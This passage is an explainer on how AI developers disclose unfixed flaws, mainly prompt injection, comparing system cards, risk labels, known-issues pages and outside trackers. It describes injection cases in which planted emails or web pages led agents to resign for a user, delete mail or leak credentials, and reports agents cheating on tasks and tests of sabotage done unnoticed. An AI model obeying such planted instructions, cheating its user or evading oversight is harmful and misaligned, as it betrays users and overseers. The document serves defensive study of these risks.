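# Disclosing Flaws in Deployed AI Systems: Publishing Unfixed Risks or Only Fixed Flaws

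## The two disclosure policies and why AI flaws make the choice hard

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or actions in response to a request. Most widely used ones run on a large language model (LLM), a statistical model that learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next. Developers release these systems with known weaknesses that they have not fully fixed, and each developer has to decide how much to tell users about those weaknesses.

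These terms come mostly from computer security. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a safety, security or other policy, whether or not an attacker is involved, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dosage. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A mitigation lowers the chance or the harm of a flaw without necessarily removing it. An unmitigated risk is one that the developer knows about but that remains wholly or partly unaddressed in a system people are using. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI flaws, uses "flaw" in the broad sense given above. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had earlier defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. That definition fits less well here because developers do expect the risks in dispute.

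Continuous disclosure means publishing known risks before they are fixed and updating the account as they change. Fixed-only disclosure means publishing a flaw only after repairing it. Few developers follow either policy strictly, and a single document can contain both. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) discusses the security of Atlas, the company's web browser with a built-in agent (a program in which a model takes actions such as clicking, typing and sending mail). The post described a new class of attacks that OpenAI's own testing had found. OpenAI published this description only after shipping an update against the attacks, which is fixed-only disclosure. But the post also stated that the wider problem behind the attacks remained open and would stay so for years.

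### Disclosure in ordinary software

Nineteenth-century locksmiths argued over whether to keep the defects of locks within the trade. Software researchers had the same argument on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where they posted their findings publicly. Full disclosure is the practice of publishing a vulnerability's details at once, whether or not the vendor (the company that makes the product) has a fix. In an October 2001 essay, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called this "information anarchy" and argued that everybody would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. The following month, in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), the security writer Bruce Schneier described the essay as part of a Microsoft campaign to restrict such information.

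Schneier's own case for openness, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007), rests on economics. A vulnerability hurts users far more than it hurts the vendor, so the vendor treats it as a public relations problem, and only publication makes that problem serious enough to act on. By this account, vendors at first ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the people who sent them. When researchers then announced vulnerabilities without details, vendors dismissed them as "theoretical". Vendors began fixing flaws once researchers published everything. This is a practitioner's recollection without figures, but it explains the form of the compromise that followed.

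That compromise is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which vendors at first called "responsible disclosure". The finder tells the vendor privately and waits for a fix or an agreed deadline before publishing. The period in which they keep the flaw secret is called an embargo. Many vendors also run a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within its scope. Schneier accepted coordinated disclosure on the condition that full disclosure stayed available as a threat. The threat depends on the deadline, since without one a vendor could put off acting on a report indefinitely. Ninety days became the common deadline. In 2021 Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, adopted a "90 + 30" rule, which gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users 30 more to install it.

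All these rules keep a bug secret for a while so that it can be fixed. This makes sense if a fix is on its way and nobody hostile finds the same bug in the meantime.

By late 2026 AI had badly weakened the second condition. On 13 November Project Zero dropped its 30-day grace period. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that attackers can now work out a vulnerability from its patch almost immediately, so secrecy after a fix protects nobody. The team will publish vulnerabilities 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the vendor has fixed them. That deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after Project Zero's change, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which covers the vulnerabilities that this AI developer finds in other people's software. From January 2027,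 Anthropic will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious cases and 45 for the rest. It said the old timelines assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that a second party was unlikely to find the same bug. It reported that such rediscoveries are becoming more common as models improve.

Both changes still rest on the assumption that most vendors can produce a fix if pressed. Anthropic makes an exception for flaws that nobody can repair quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard, and negotiates a timetable for them. Many flaws in AI models can't be repaired quickly either, and for some of them it may be impossible to set a timetable.

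### Why a fix may never come

The clearest example is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in content an AI system reads make it act against its user's wishes. It is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and a poorly written site passes it to its database, which runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025) argues that the resemblance misleads people. David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security. Programmers can stop SQL injection at its root with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

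A language model has no equivalent place for the barrier. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and it predicts the next token from all of them together. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model may obey that line. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions over instruction-like text in a document, or they can mark the document as data. These measures help, but the underlying technology still does not separate instructions from data. Blocking suspicious phrases helps least, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

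More generally, flaws in a model are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. Programmers can usually fix a software vulnerability by correcting the lines of code responsible, but a model's behaviour comes from training. Cattell and colleagues point out that the remedy may therefore be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, each of which is a far larger undertaking than a patch. A model's behaviour is also probabilistic. The same attack can fail on one try and work on the next, so there is no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. They give the example of a spam filter. Everyone expects it to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around the filter is useful. Similarly, if a jailbreak (an input that makes a model give help its developer meant it to refuse) works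 once, that may be noise, but a method that works half the time is a vulnerability.

A mitigation therefore usually changes the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that succeed under stated conditions. For example, OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and trained its GPT-5.6 models on the injections it produced. One family of attacks that GPT-Red discovered had worked more than 95% of the time against the earlier GPT-5.1, and The Hacker News (2026) reported a rate below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. In August 2026, OpenAI published further results in the GPT-5.6 system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks when they arrived directly in the chat. The average attack success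 rate was 3.77% when the instructions were in content that an agent was processing.

The number of attempts an attacker can make determines how reassuring a 3.77% success rate is. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3.77%, an attacker who tries twenty times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, a hundred attempts give about a 39% chance.

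Real attempts are not independent, though, and success rates in one setting do not carry over exactly to another. The 0.5% figure comes from a public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran with several AI developers and two government institutes (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from late 2025, and 8,648 succeeded. Every model was attacked successfully at least once, with success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the contestants could read the whole conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and the organisers call their results an upper bound.

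A less generous test turned out differently. Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, described an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying instructions in email. People made about 6,000 attempts to get a secret out of it, and all of them failed. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about thirty should have worked. Willison concluded that the developers' training does make these attacks much harder, but he still would not recommend deploying such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right, because 6,000 failures are good evidence of a low success rate in one set-up but cannot establish that the rate is zero.

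Prompt injection attacks can also work across different developers' models. The contest's models came from nine developers, and Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and against several model families. Contestants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the overlap may look larger than it is. An embargo is still hard to arrange for such a flaw, because no single developer can fix it for everyone and the first to publish may expose other companies' products. Longpre and colleagues note that organisations that receive a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to contact every affected developer separately.

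Finally, some flaws have no known complete remedy. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering directed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It added that the nature of the attack makes deterministic security guarantees difficult, and that it aimed to lower the risk over time. OpenAI had a commercial reason to sound more optimistic, since it was selling the browser the post discussed. The NCSC, which had no product to sell, had published much the same view two weeks earlier. David C thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. He told organisations to manage the residual risk, and suggested that an LLM may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate it.

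Attack success rates are lower in 2026, but specialists' advice has not changed. In August the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranked prompt injection first among threats to LLM applications for the third year running. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's view is that fewer clean attacks reach the public record because security teams fight prompt injection hard. That is plausible, but the count could also be low because criminals have so far found easier ways in. Either way, OWASP tells designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

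Many flaws in AI products are more conventional. A bug in the software libraries around a model, for example, is an ordinary vulnerability that can be patched, and Cattell and colleagues list several that were handled through the usual disclosure process. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, call it an open question whether AI vulnerabilities are distinct enough from conventional ones to need their own disclosure policies. Even with prompt injection, a developer can make a product safer by blocking a particular route to harm, though the model remains as easy to mislead as before. An agent that reads strangers' email but has no ability to send any cannot forward a tax return, even if a message completely misleads it.

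### What happens to a flaw without a fix

Disclosure policies differ most when a flaw is not completely fixed. Full and coordinated disclosure are policies for whoever finds the flaw, often an outsider, while continuous and fixed-only disclosure are for the developer.

| Policy | When the public learns of a flaw | If no complete fix ever comes |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | At once | The details are already public |
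| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | After the fix, or when the deadline expires | The finder publishes at the deadline, with the flaw still open |
| Coordinated disclosure without a deadline | When the vendor has a fix | The finder goes on waiting |
| Fixed-only disclosure | After the repair | The developer never announces it |
| Continuous disclosure | While the flaw is open | The developer lists it and keeps the entry up to date |

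Under strict fixed-only disclosure, then, a developer would never publicly report prompt injection. The policy delays news of a flaw until it is fixed, which might take six weeks for an ordinary bug. A flaw that lasts as long as the technology would never be disclosed, even if nobody at the company decided to keep it secret.

In practice the silence would be only partial, because a developer could disclose the parts of a flaw it had fixed. OpenAI's December post describes one such part. The company's automated attacker planted an email that told the Atlas agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI used the attack to harden the agent and then published the demonstration. A company with a fixed-only policy could have published the same demonstration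 without mentioning what remained unfixed. Each sentence would have been accurate, but many readers would have concluded that the problem was solved.

A policy of publishing only fixed flaws also needs a definition of "fixed", which for a flaw measured by its success rate means choosing a threshold. A fall from 95% to below 10% could count as a fix or as a vulnerability that still works one time in eleven or twelve. Project Zero had a similar difficulty with conventional products. Silvanovich writes that the team often went back and forth with a vendor several times to agree whether a bug was fixed, and that code the vendor does not ship to users is especially hard to judge. The team will still track fixes, but they no longer determine when it publishes. Most consumer AI models run on the developer's own servers. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of these models cannot see which version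 they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem once the developer has changed the model. Outsiders therefore have little means of checking a developer's claim that a flaw is fixed.

### Four levels of detail

People who argue about publishing unfixed flaws often have different levels of disclosure in mind. A developer can disclose that a class of flaw exists, how often attempts to exploit it succeed, the conditions under which they succeed, or a working example. Each level gives more information to users and more help to attackers than the one before.

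The barest kind of disclosure is a notice that a risk exists. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026), are an example. Project Zero gives such notices more systematically for conventional software. Since July 2025, it has announced the vendor, product and deadline within about a week of reporting a vulnerability. Willis (2025) called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers", since the team withholds all technical details until the deadline. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's running list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed more than forty open vulnerabilities and six more whose deadline had passed without a fix. Five of those six were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

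In 2007, Schneier objected that vendors found bare notices easy to dismiss. By September 2026, the worry was that they reveal too much. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found a vulnerability from little more than a rumour of it. That finding concerns conventional code, where a searcher can use a hint to decide which part of a program to examine. Saying that a browser agent is open to prompt injection gives an attacker almost no new information, because everyone in the field already knows it. A notice about an unfamiliar class of flaw would reveal more.

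A success rate adds a sense of scale. It is also the level of disclosure at which AI differs most from ordinary software, where a working exploit usually works reliably. To interpret the rate, readers need to know whether it counts single attempts or persistent attackers, how skilled those attackers were, and which safeguards were running. For example, the 0.05% and 3.77% rates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in large part because the attacks arrived by different routes.

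Users who know the conditions that favor an attack can also change some of them. OpenAI's post advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it did not need, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to give narrow instructions rather than broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This advice implies that an attack works best against an agent with access to many accounts and a vague brief. An attacker can infer that too, but it reveals far less than the wording of a successful attack would.

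The working example supplies that wording. It is the best evidence that a flaw is real, and it lets other researchers test their own systems, but anyone can copy it. Culp's criticism of "information anarchy" was about publishing working examples, and it mostly doesn't apply to announcing that a flaw exists or reporting a success rate. Likewise, a good argument for publishing success rates doesn't justify publishing attack strings.

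Dziemian and colleagues chose a different level of disclosure for each audience. Everyone can read the attack success rates for all 13 models and download the test environment, without the attack strings. The team also published 95 working attacks on Qwen, a model whose weights anyone can download, after checking that none of them worked on a proprietary model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the openly available ones. Only the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received the whole set of attacks.

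## What developers publish about risks they have not fixed

A developer can disclose an unfixed risk through a notice on a settings screen, an entry on a page of known issues, a success rate in a system card or a discussion in a periodic report on all its models. Outside testers also publish their own results. These disclosures differ in what they reveal, who updates them and what causes an entry to be removed.

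### Labels on risky features

In February 2026 OpenAI began labeling a short list of features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and its coding assistant Codex as "Elevated Risk". OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that some features that use the network carry risks the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and that users should be able to decide whether to accept them. Its example is Codex, which programmers can give internet access so that it can look up documentation. The settings screen for this access now shows the label, with an explanation of what changes, what risks follow and when the access is appropriate.

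According to OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels*, prompt injection is the most common reason a feature gets a label. The label includes no figures, so users learn that a feature is open to attack but not how often attacks succeed.

OpenAI alone decides when a label comes off. In February it wrote that it will remove a label once security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". The help page makes a weaker commitment, that OpenAI "may remove" the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither version includes a threshold, a named test or an outside check, so users can't tell from a label's removal whether attacks have become much rarer or OpenAI has become more tolerant of them.

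On the help page, OpenAI also excludes labelled features from the standard warranties for its generally available services. It tells users to turn these features on only if they understand and are comfortable with the additional risks. The label therefore shifts some of the risk onto users as well as informing them. That may give OpenAI a reason to keep the labels, despite the commercial reason to remove them.

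Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI introduced in the same post, is an optional setting for people who don't want to accept the risk. It limits or turns off features through which a misled model could send private data to an attacker. Browsing, for example, uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI disables some features entirely because it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety" for them. It offered the mode to organisations first, extended it to personal accounts in June 2026, and said that most users don't need it. The restricted features include live web access, Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads. Even people who never switch the mode on can learn more about where the open risk lies from that list than from a label that looks the same everywhere.

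### A page of known issues

Google disclosed specific unfixed risks in Antigravity, a coding tool in which an AI agent writes and runs code, including how an attacker could exploit them. Google released the tool in November 2025, and within days researchers were showing how to attack it. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, described a demonstration by the security researchers at PromptArmor in which a web page posing as a technical guide led the agent to collect the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside site. Willison added that a public Google page already listed data theft and code execution, both through prompt injection of the tool's browser agent, as "known issues" that Google was working to fix.

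In Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote that Google started documenting the issues publicly after researchers began reporting them. Rehberger had reported some of the same weaknesses to Windsurf, the company whose code Google licensed as the basis for Antigravity, in May 2025, six months before Google's users could read about them. It is unclear whether Google's own security team knew about them at launch, but Rehberger guessed that the release had caught the team off guard.

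A company's list of known issues covers only what the company considers an issue. Willison quotes another researcher who had reported a way to leak data by displaying images and said Google classed the report as intended behaviour. Once a flaw is on the list, researchers no longer earn a bug bounty for reporting it.

The natural rule is to remove an entry when its fix ships. This works fairly well for Antigravity's flaws, because Rehberger considered most of them relatively simple to fix. Google could, for instance, require the user to approve any consequential action. The rule works less well for the underlying weakness, which is that the model is easy to mislead. Rehberger also showed that Google's Gemini models follow instructions written in invisible characters, a problem he first reported when the company's chatbot was still called Bard. If Google blocked every listed route of attack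 and then cleared the page, the page would no longer mention this weakness, even though the model would still be just as easy to mislead.

### Attack success rates

Anthropic has published more figures than its competitors on how often attacks succeed. In August 2025 it began piloting a browser extension, Claude for Chrome, with 1,000 paying users. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported a test of 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, in which 23.6% of attacks succeeded without mitigations and 11.2% succeeded with them. In one successful attack, an email made to look like an employer's security notice asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking the user to confirm. The new mitigations stopped that attack. Anthropic wrote that it still had to fix some vulnerabilities before releasing the extension generally.

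Anthropic published an unflattering number about a product on the day it gave the product to users, which was a strong form of continuous disclosure. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents was a good idea at all.

The 11.2% is a share of deliberate attacks, and most web pages contain none. A user's risk also depends on how often they encounter an attack, which Anthropic's test did not measure. Anthropic also ran all its tests in autonomous mode, where the agent takes most steps without asking for approval. A user who approved each action by hand would have had another chance to notice an attack.

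### What repeated attempts reveal

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows why a single attack success rate is not enough. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, attacked the model with Shade, an automated tool that improves its attacks as it goes. In one test, the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Anthropic reported that when the model used extended thinking (where it reasons at length before acting) and had no added safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts.

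These two figures do not fit the formula for independent attempts. With a 17.8% chance of success each time, 1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ passes 99% at the 24th attempt. By the 200th, the chance of having failed every time would be far below one in a trillion, yet Shade failed on more than a fifth of its goals.

The figures differ because 17.8% is the average success rate per attempt over all the goals in the test, while 78.6% is the share of goals that Shade achieved at least once. Every 200-attempt figure in the card's computer-use results is a multiple of 1/14, and a later Anthropic card describes the computer-use test as having 14 cases, so 78.6% is almost certainly 11 goals out of 14. Shade failed at three goals in all 200 attempts and succeeded at the other 11 in an average of about 23% of attempts.

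The average therefore describes hardly anyone's situation. If a user's task resembles one of the 11 goals that Shade achieved, a patient attacker will probably get through. If it resembles one of the other three, the risk is much smaller, though not necessarily zero. With a true rate of 1.5% per attempt, 200 straight failures would still happen about one time in twenty. (This treats attempts as independent, which is only roughly right for an attacker that learns from its failures.)

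Safeguards cut the single-attempt rate from 17.8% to 9.7%, almost by half. Over 200 attempts, they cut it from 78.6% to 57.1%, or from 11 goals to eight. A developer that published only the single-attempt figures would make its safeguards look more effective than they are against a persistent attacker.

Anthropic cautioned that real rates would probably be lower, since Gray Swan had optimised its attacker against Claude and the test scenarios were simplified. That caution is reasonable, and it also suggests that such figures are mainly useful for comparing configurations.

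### Attacker, surface and safeguards

The same card reports very different attack success rates for the same model in other environments. In coding, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6, even with 200 attempts per goal. In a web browser, a different attacker succeeded in 0.29% of attempts and 2.06% of scenarios. An advertiser or a critic could therefore truthfully quote whichever figure suited them, from 0% to 78.6%.

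Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, also updates the results for the earlier Claude Opus 5. The table below shows the updated results for Opus 5 with thinking switched on. The added safeguards are probes, which scan incoming content for hidden instructions. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that can block a dangerous action before the agent takes it.

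| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 |
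| Browser, attacks by professional testers | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, but changing the attacker raised the success rate from under 3% to over 90%. Gray Swan had trained the new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and had optimised it on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a picture of real attacks. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and each failed attempt raises their chance of being caught. The result therefore doesn't show that nine in ten real attacks on Opus 5 would work, but it does show that the 2.68% rate reflected the weakness of the earlier attacker as much as the strength of the model. Anthropic could have continued to report only the lower figure, but said it will use the stronger attacker as its main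 coding test from now on.

Changing the attacker also reversed the ranking of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 looked safer against the earlier Shade, which succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger attacker, though it still failed in 56.87% of attempts.

Some of these figures don't describe the model they are listed under. When a classifier suspects that a request to Fable 5.1 concerns hacking, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the earlier coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests it handled, and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 369 are not a fair sample, because the attacks most likely to trigger the classifier may also be the most effective, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is nearly immune.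 The combined rate is still the relevant one for users, because their requests are rerouted in the same way. The breakdown also shows that the classifier, a safeguard against help with hacking, was making attacks more successful by passing requests to the older model. Anthropic said it was working on how its classifiers interact.

Safeguards can also raise false alarms, which an attack success rate doesn't measure. The browser safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.6 let through 0.08% of attempted attacks, up from 0.03% with the previous safeguards, but raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use. A developer that aimed only to publish a low attack success rate would have kept the older version and interrupted its users far more often.

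### Comparing rates over time

Anthropic's browser figures fell from 11.2% in August 2025 to zero a year later. Much of that drop is real progress, but the tests also changed during that period.

In November 2025 Anthropic tested the extension against an attacker that combined many techniques already known to work and made 100 attempts in each environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". By the summer of 2026, no attack in the company's original browser test worked against its newest models. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that Anthropic had replaced that test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional testers.

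Anthropic then ran the old model, Opus 4.5, on the new test. With the best safeguards available in November 2025, it failed 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the 1.4% rate Anthropic had reported that month. Changes to the grading and to the model's thinking setting may explain part of the difference, but stronger attacks are the most likely main cause. Anthropic had reported its result correctly, but the product people used in November was much more exposed to a skilled attacker than the 1.4% figure suggested.

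The harder test also gives the best evidence of improvement, because old and new models faced the same attacks. Without added safeguards, Opus 4.5 failed 17.6% of the time and Opus 5 failed 3.8%. With current safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it had checked the successful attacks by hand, found them all in low-severity scenarios and was working to mitigate them, which makes this a disclosure of an unfixed flaw, though a small one.

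A model's published rate can also rise or fall later. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers with 100 attempts broke through 63% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. Three months later, the Opus 4.6 card put Opus 4.5 at 16.5% without extended thinking. The testers had corrected grading errors, and Anthropic had stopped counting attacks that come from the user rather than from a third party. The rate for Opus 5 rose, though the model had presumably not become weaker. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on another Gray Swan benchmark. The September card reports 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added.

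Developers correct system cards after release. Anthropic (2025) keeps a dated change log in the card for Opus 4.5, and its entries for one day in December fix typos and clarify a point about training. But the new measurements of Opus 4.5 described above appeared in a later model's card and a product announcement, so a system card mostly describes what was known at release. The September card also omits benchmark results for some older models that contestants had targeted in recent public contests, because attacks tailored to a model make it look worse than the others. This makes the comparison fairer, but people who still use those models don't get a current figure.

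Users are more likely to see a help page than a system card. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells them that "the risk is not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension for financial accounts, legal documents or medical information. It also gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for Opus 4.8, in a test that combines known effective techniques. That description resembles the easier November test much more than the harder one that followed, so the page's cautious advice is a better guide than the figure.

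### Periodic risk reports

Anthropic publishes a system card when it releases a model. It also publishes a Risk Report that covers its models together, including some it has not released. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), a new Risk Report comes out every three to six months. The 14 August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and assesses broad dangers rather than particular attacks. These include help with chemical or biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

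Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In the September system card, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The report also revealed Model 2, an internal system more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, and outsiders could hardly have learned of it otherwise.

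The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that Anthropic's most serious admission was that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security content, Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of it. The commentary adds that Anthropic kept its rating for automated AI research at "low" but with less confidence, since its best tests no longer distinguish between stronger and weaker models.

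The document therefore covers both a fixed flaw and an unfixed risk. Anthropic described the classifier gap four months after it had ended, so a developer that discloses only fixed flaws could have published the same account. That developer would have omitted the misalignment rating, which concerns a risk that was still open in models people were using.

The ratings are harder to interpret than attack success rates because "low" has no unit. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August report after initial scepticism about the series. He thought Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. Three months later, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the company's assessments against its own risk thresholds remain "a function of vibes", meaning that it gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. He thought the resulting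 decisions were usually good, but disagreed with one about AI research.

Anthropic has tried to make such judgements easier to check. In February 2026 it published a separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that the report listed conditions under which its conclusions would no longer hold. One was a model scoring above 60% on a test of completing suspicious tasks unnoticed; Opus 4.6 had scored 18%. Another was having fewer than 25 technical staff with a meaningful view of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's labels have no such conditions. Outsiders can check the first condition whenever Anthropic publishes a score, but they must rely on the company's own account for the second.

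Anthropic publishes the reports with some passages removed. In the sabotage report, Anthropic said it removes text that would make misuse more likely, and text that would give away commercial secrets when the public benefit is too small to justify it. It had used almost the same wording in a 2025 pilot report. The August report lists the scope and transparency of redactions among the changes to the company's policy since the previous edition.

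The argument about levels of detail supports withholding information to prevent misuse, since some descriptions of a weakness help attackers more than they help anyone else. Withholding it for commercial reasons is more troubling, because Anthropic decides how large the public benefit of disclosure is and has an interest in finding it small. Mowshowitz viewed the August report favourably on the assumption that the company was not leaving out the worst problems, but readers of the public version can't test that assumption.

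Outside reviewers can check to some extent whether a developer's redactions are justified. For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic showed all the removed text to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version of the February 2026 Risk Report with five passages that the public version lacks. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on evidence the public can't see. Readers can at least tell that something is missing and ask about it, because the contents page Anthropic published in February has an entry reading "Appendix redacted".

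### Outside trackers

Independent testers can publish results whether or not the developer does. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks in early December 2026. The company writes the tests, runs new models on them and says it publishes every result. The latest entry in its changelog was from 2 December. The tracker is closer to continuous disclosure than a system card is, because the company can add results long after a model's release.

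Most of the headline figures concern misuse rather than prompt injection. Attempts to get help from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same month, were 5.7% and 6.2%. The tracker also records how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, which Gray Swan calls reward hacking. Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Reward hacking is a flaw in the broad sense, since an agent can cheat its user without any attacker.

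The jailbreak figures are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, a 1.4% success rate would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding within fifty attempts, though the Opus 4.6 results show that real results can differ greatly from this estimate. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, an independent tester, found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 had no equivalent figure.

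Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders must trust the results. Gray Swan is only partly an outsider, because it runs tests for Anthropic's system cards while also ranking Anthropic's models against their competitors. It publishes an independence policy and invites people to report errors. It has also found errors of its own. According to the September card, Gray Swan had labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" when the models were thinking, and the new figures correct this.

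Anthropic's September card includes Gray Swan's comparison of several developers' models on prompt injection. The attacks came from public contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues ran, and Gray Swan picked ones that worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their safeguards against prompt injection, while the other developers' public services may have had some running, so this difference probably did not favor Claude. But Anthropic wrote the card for its own product and chose which results to include.

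### How the developers' documents compare

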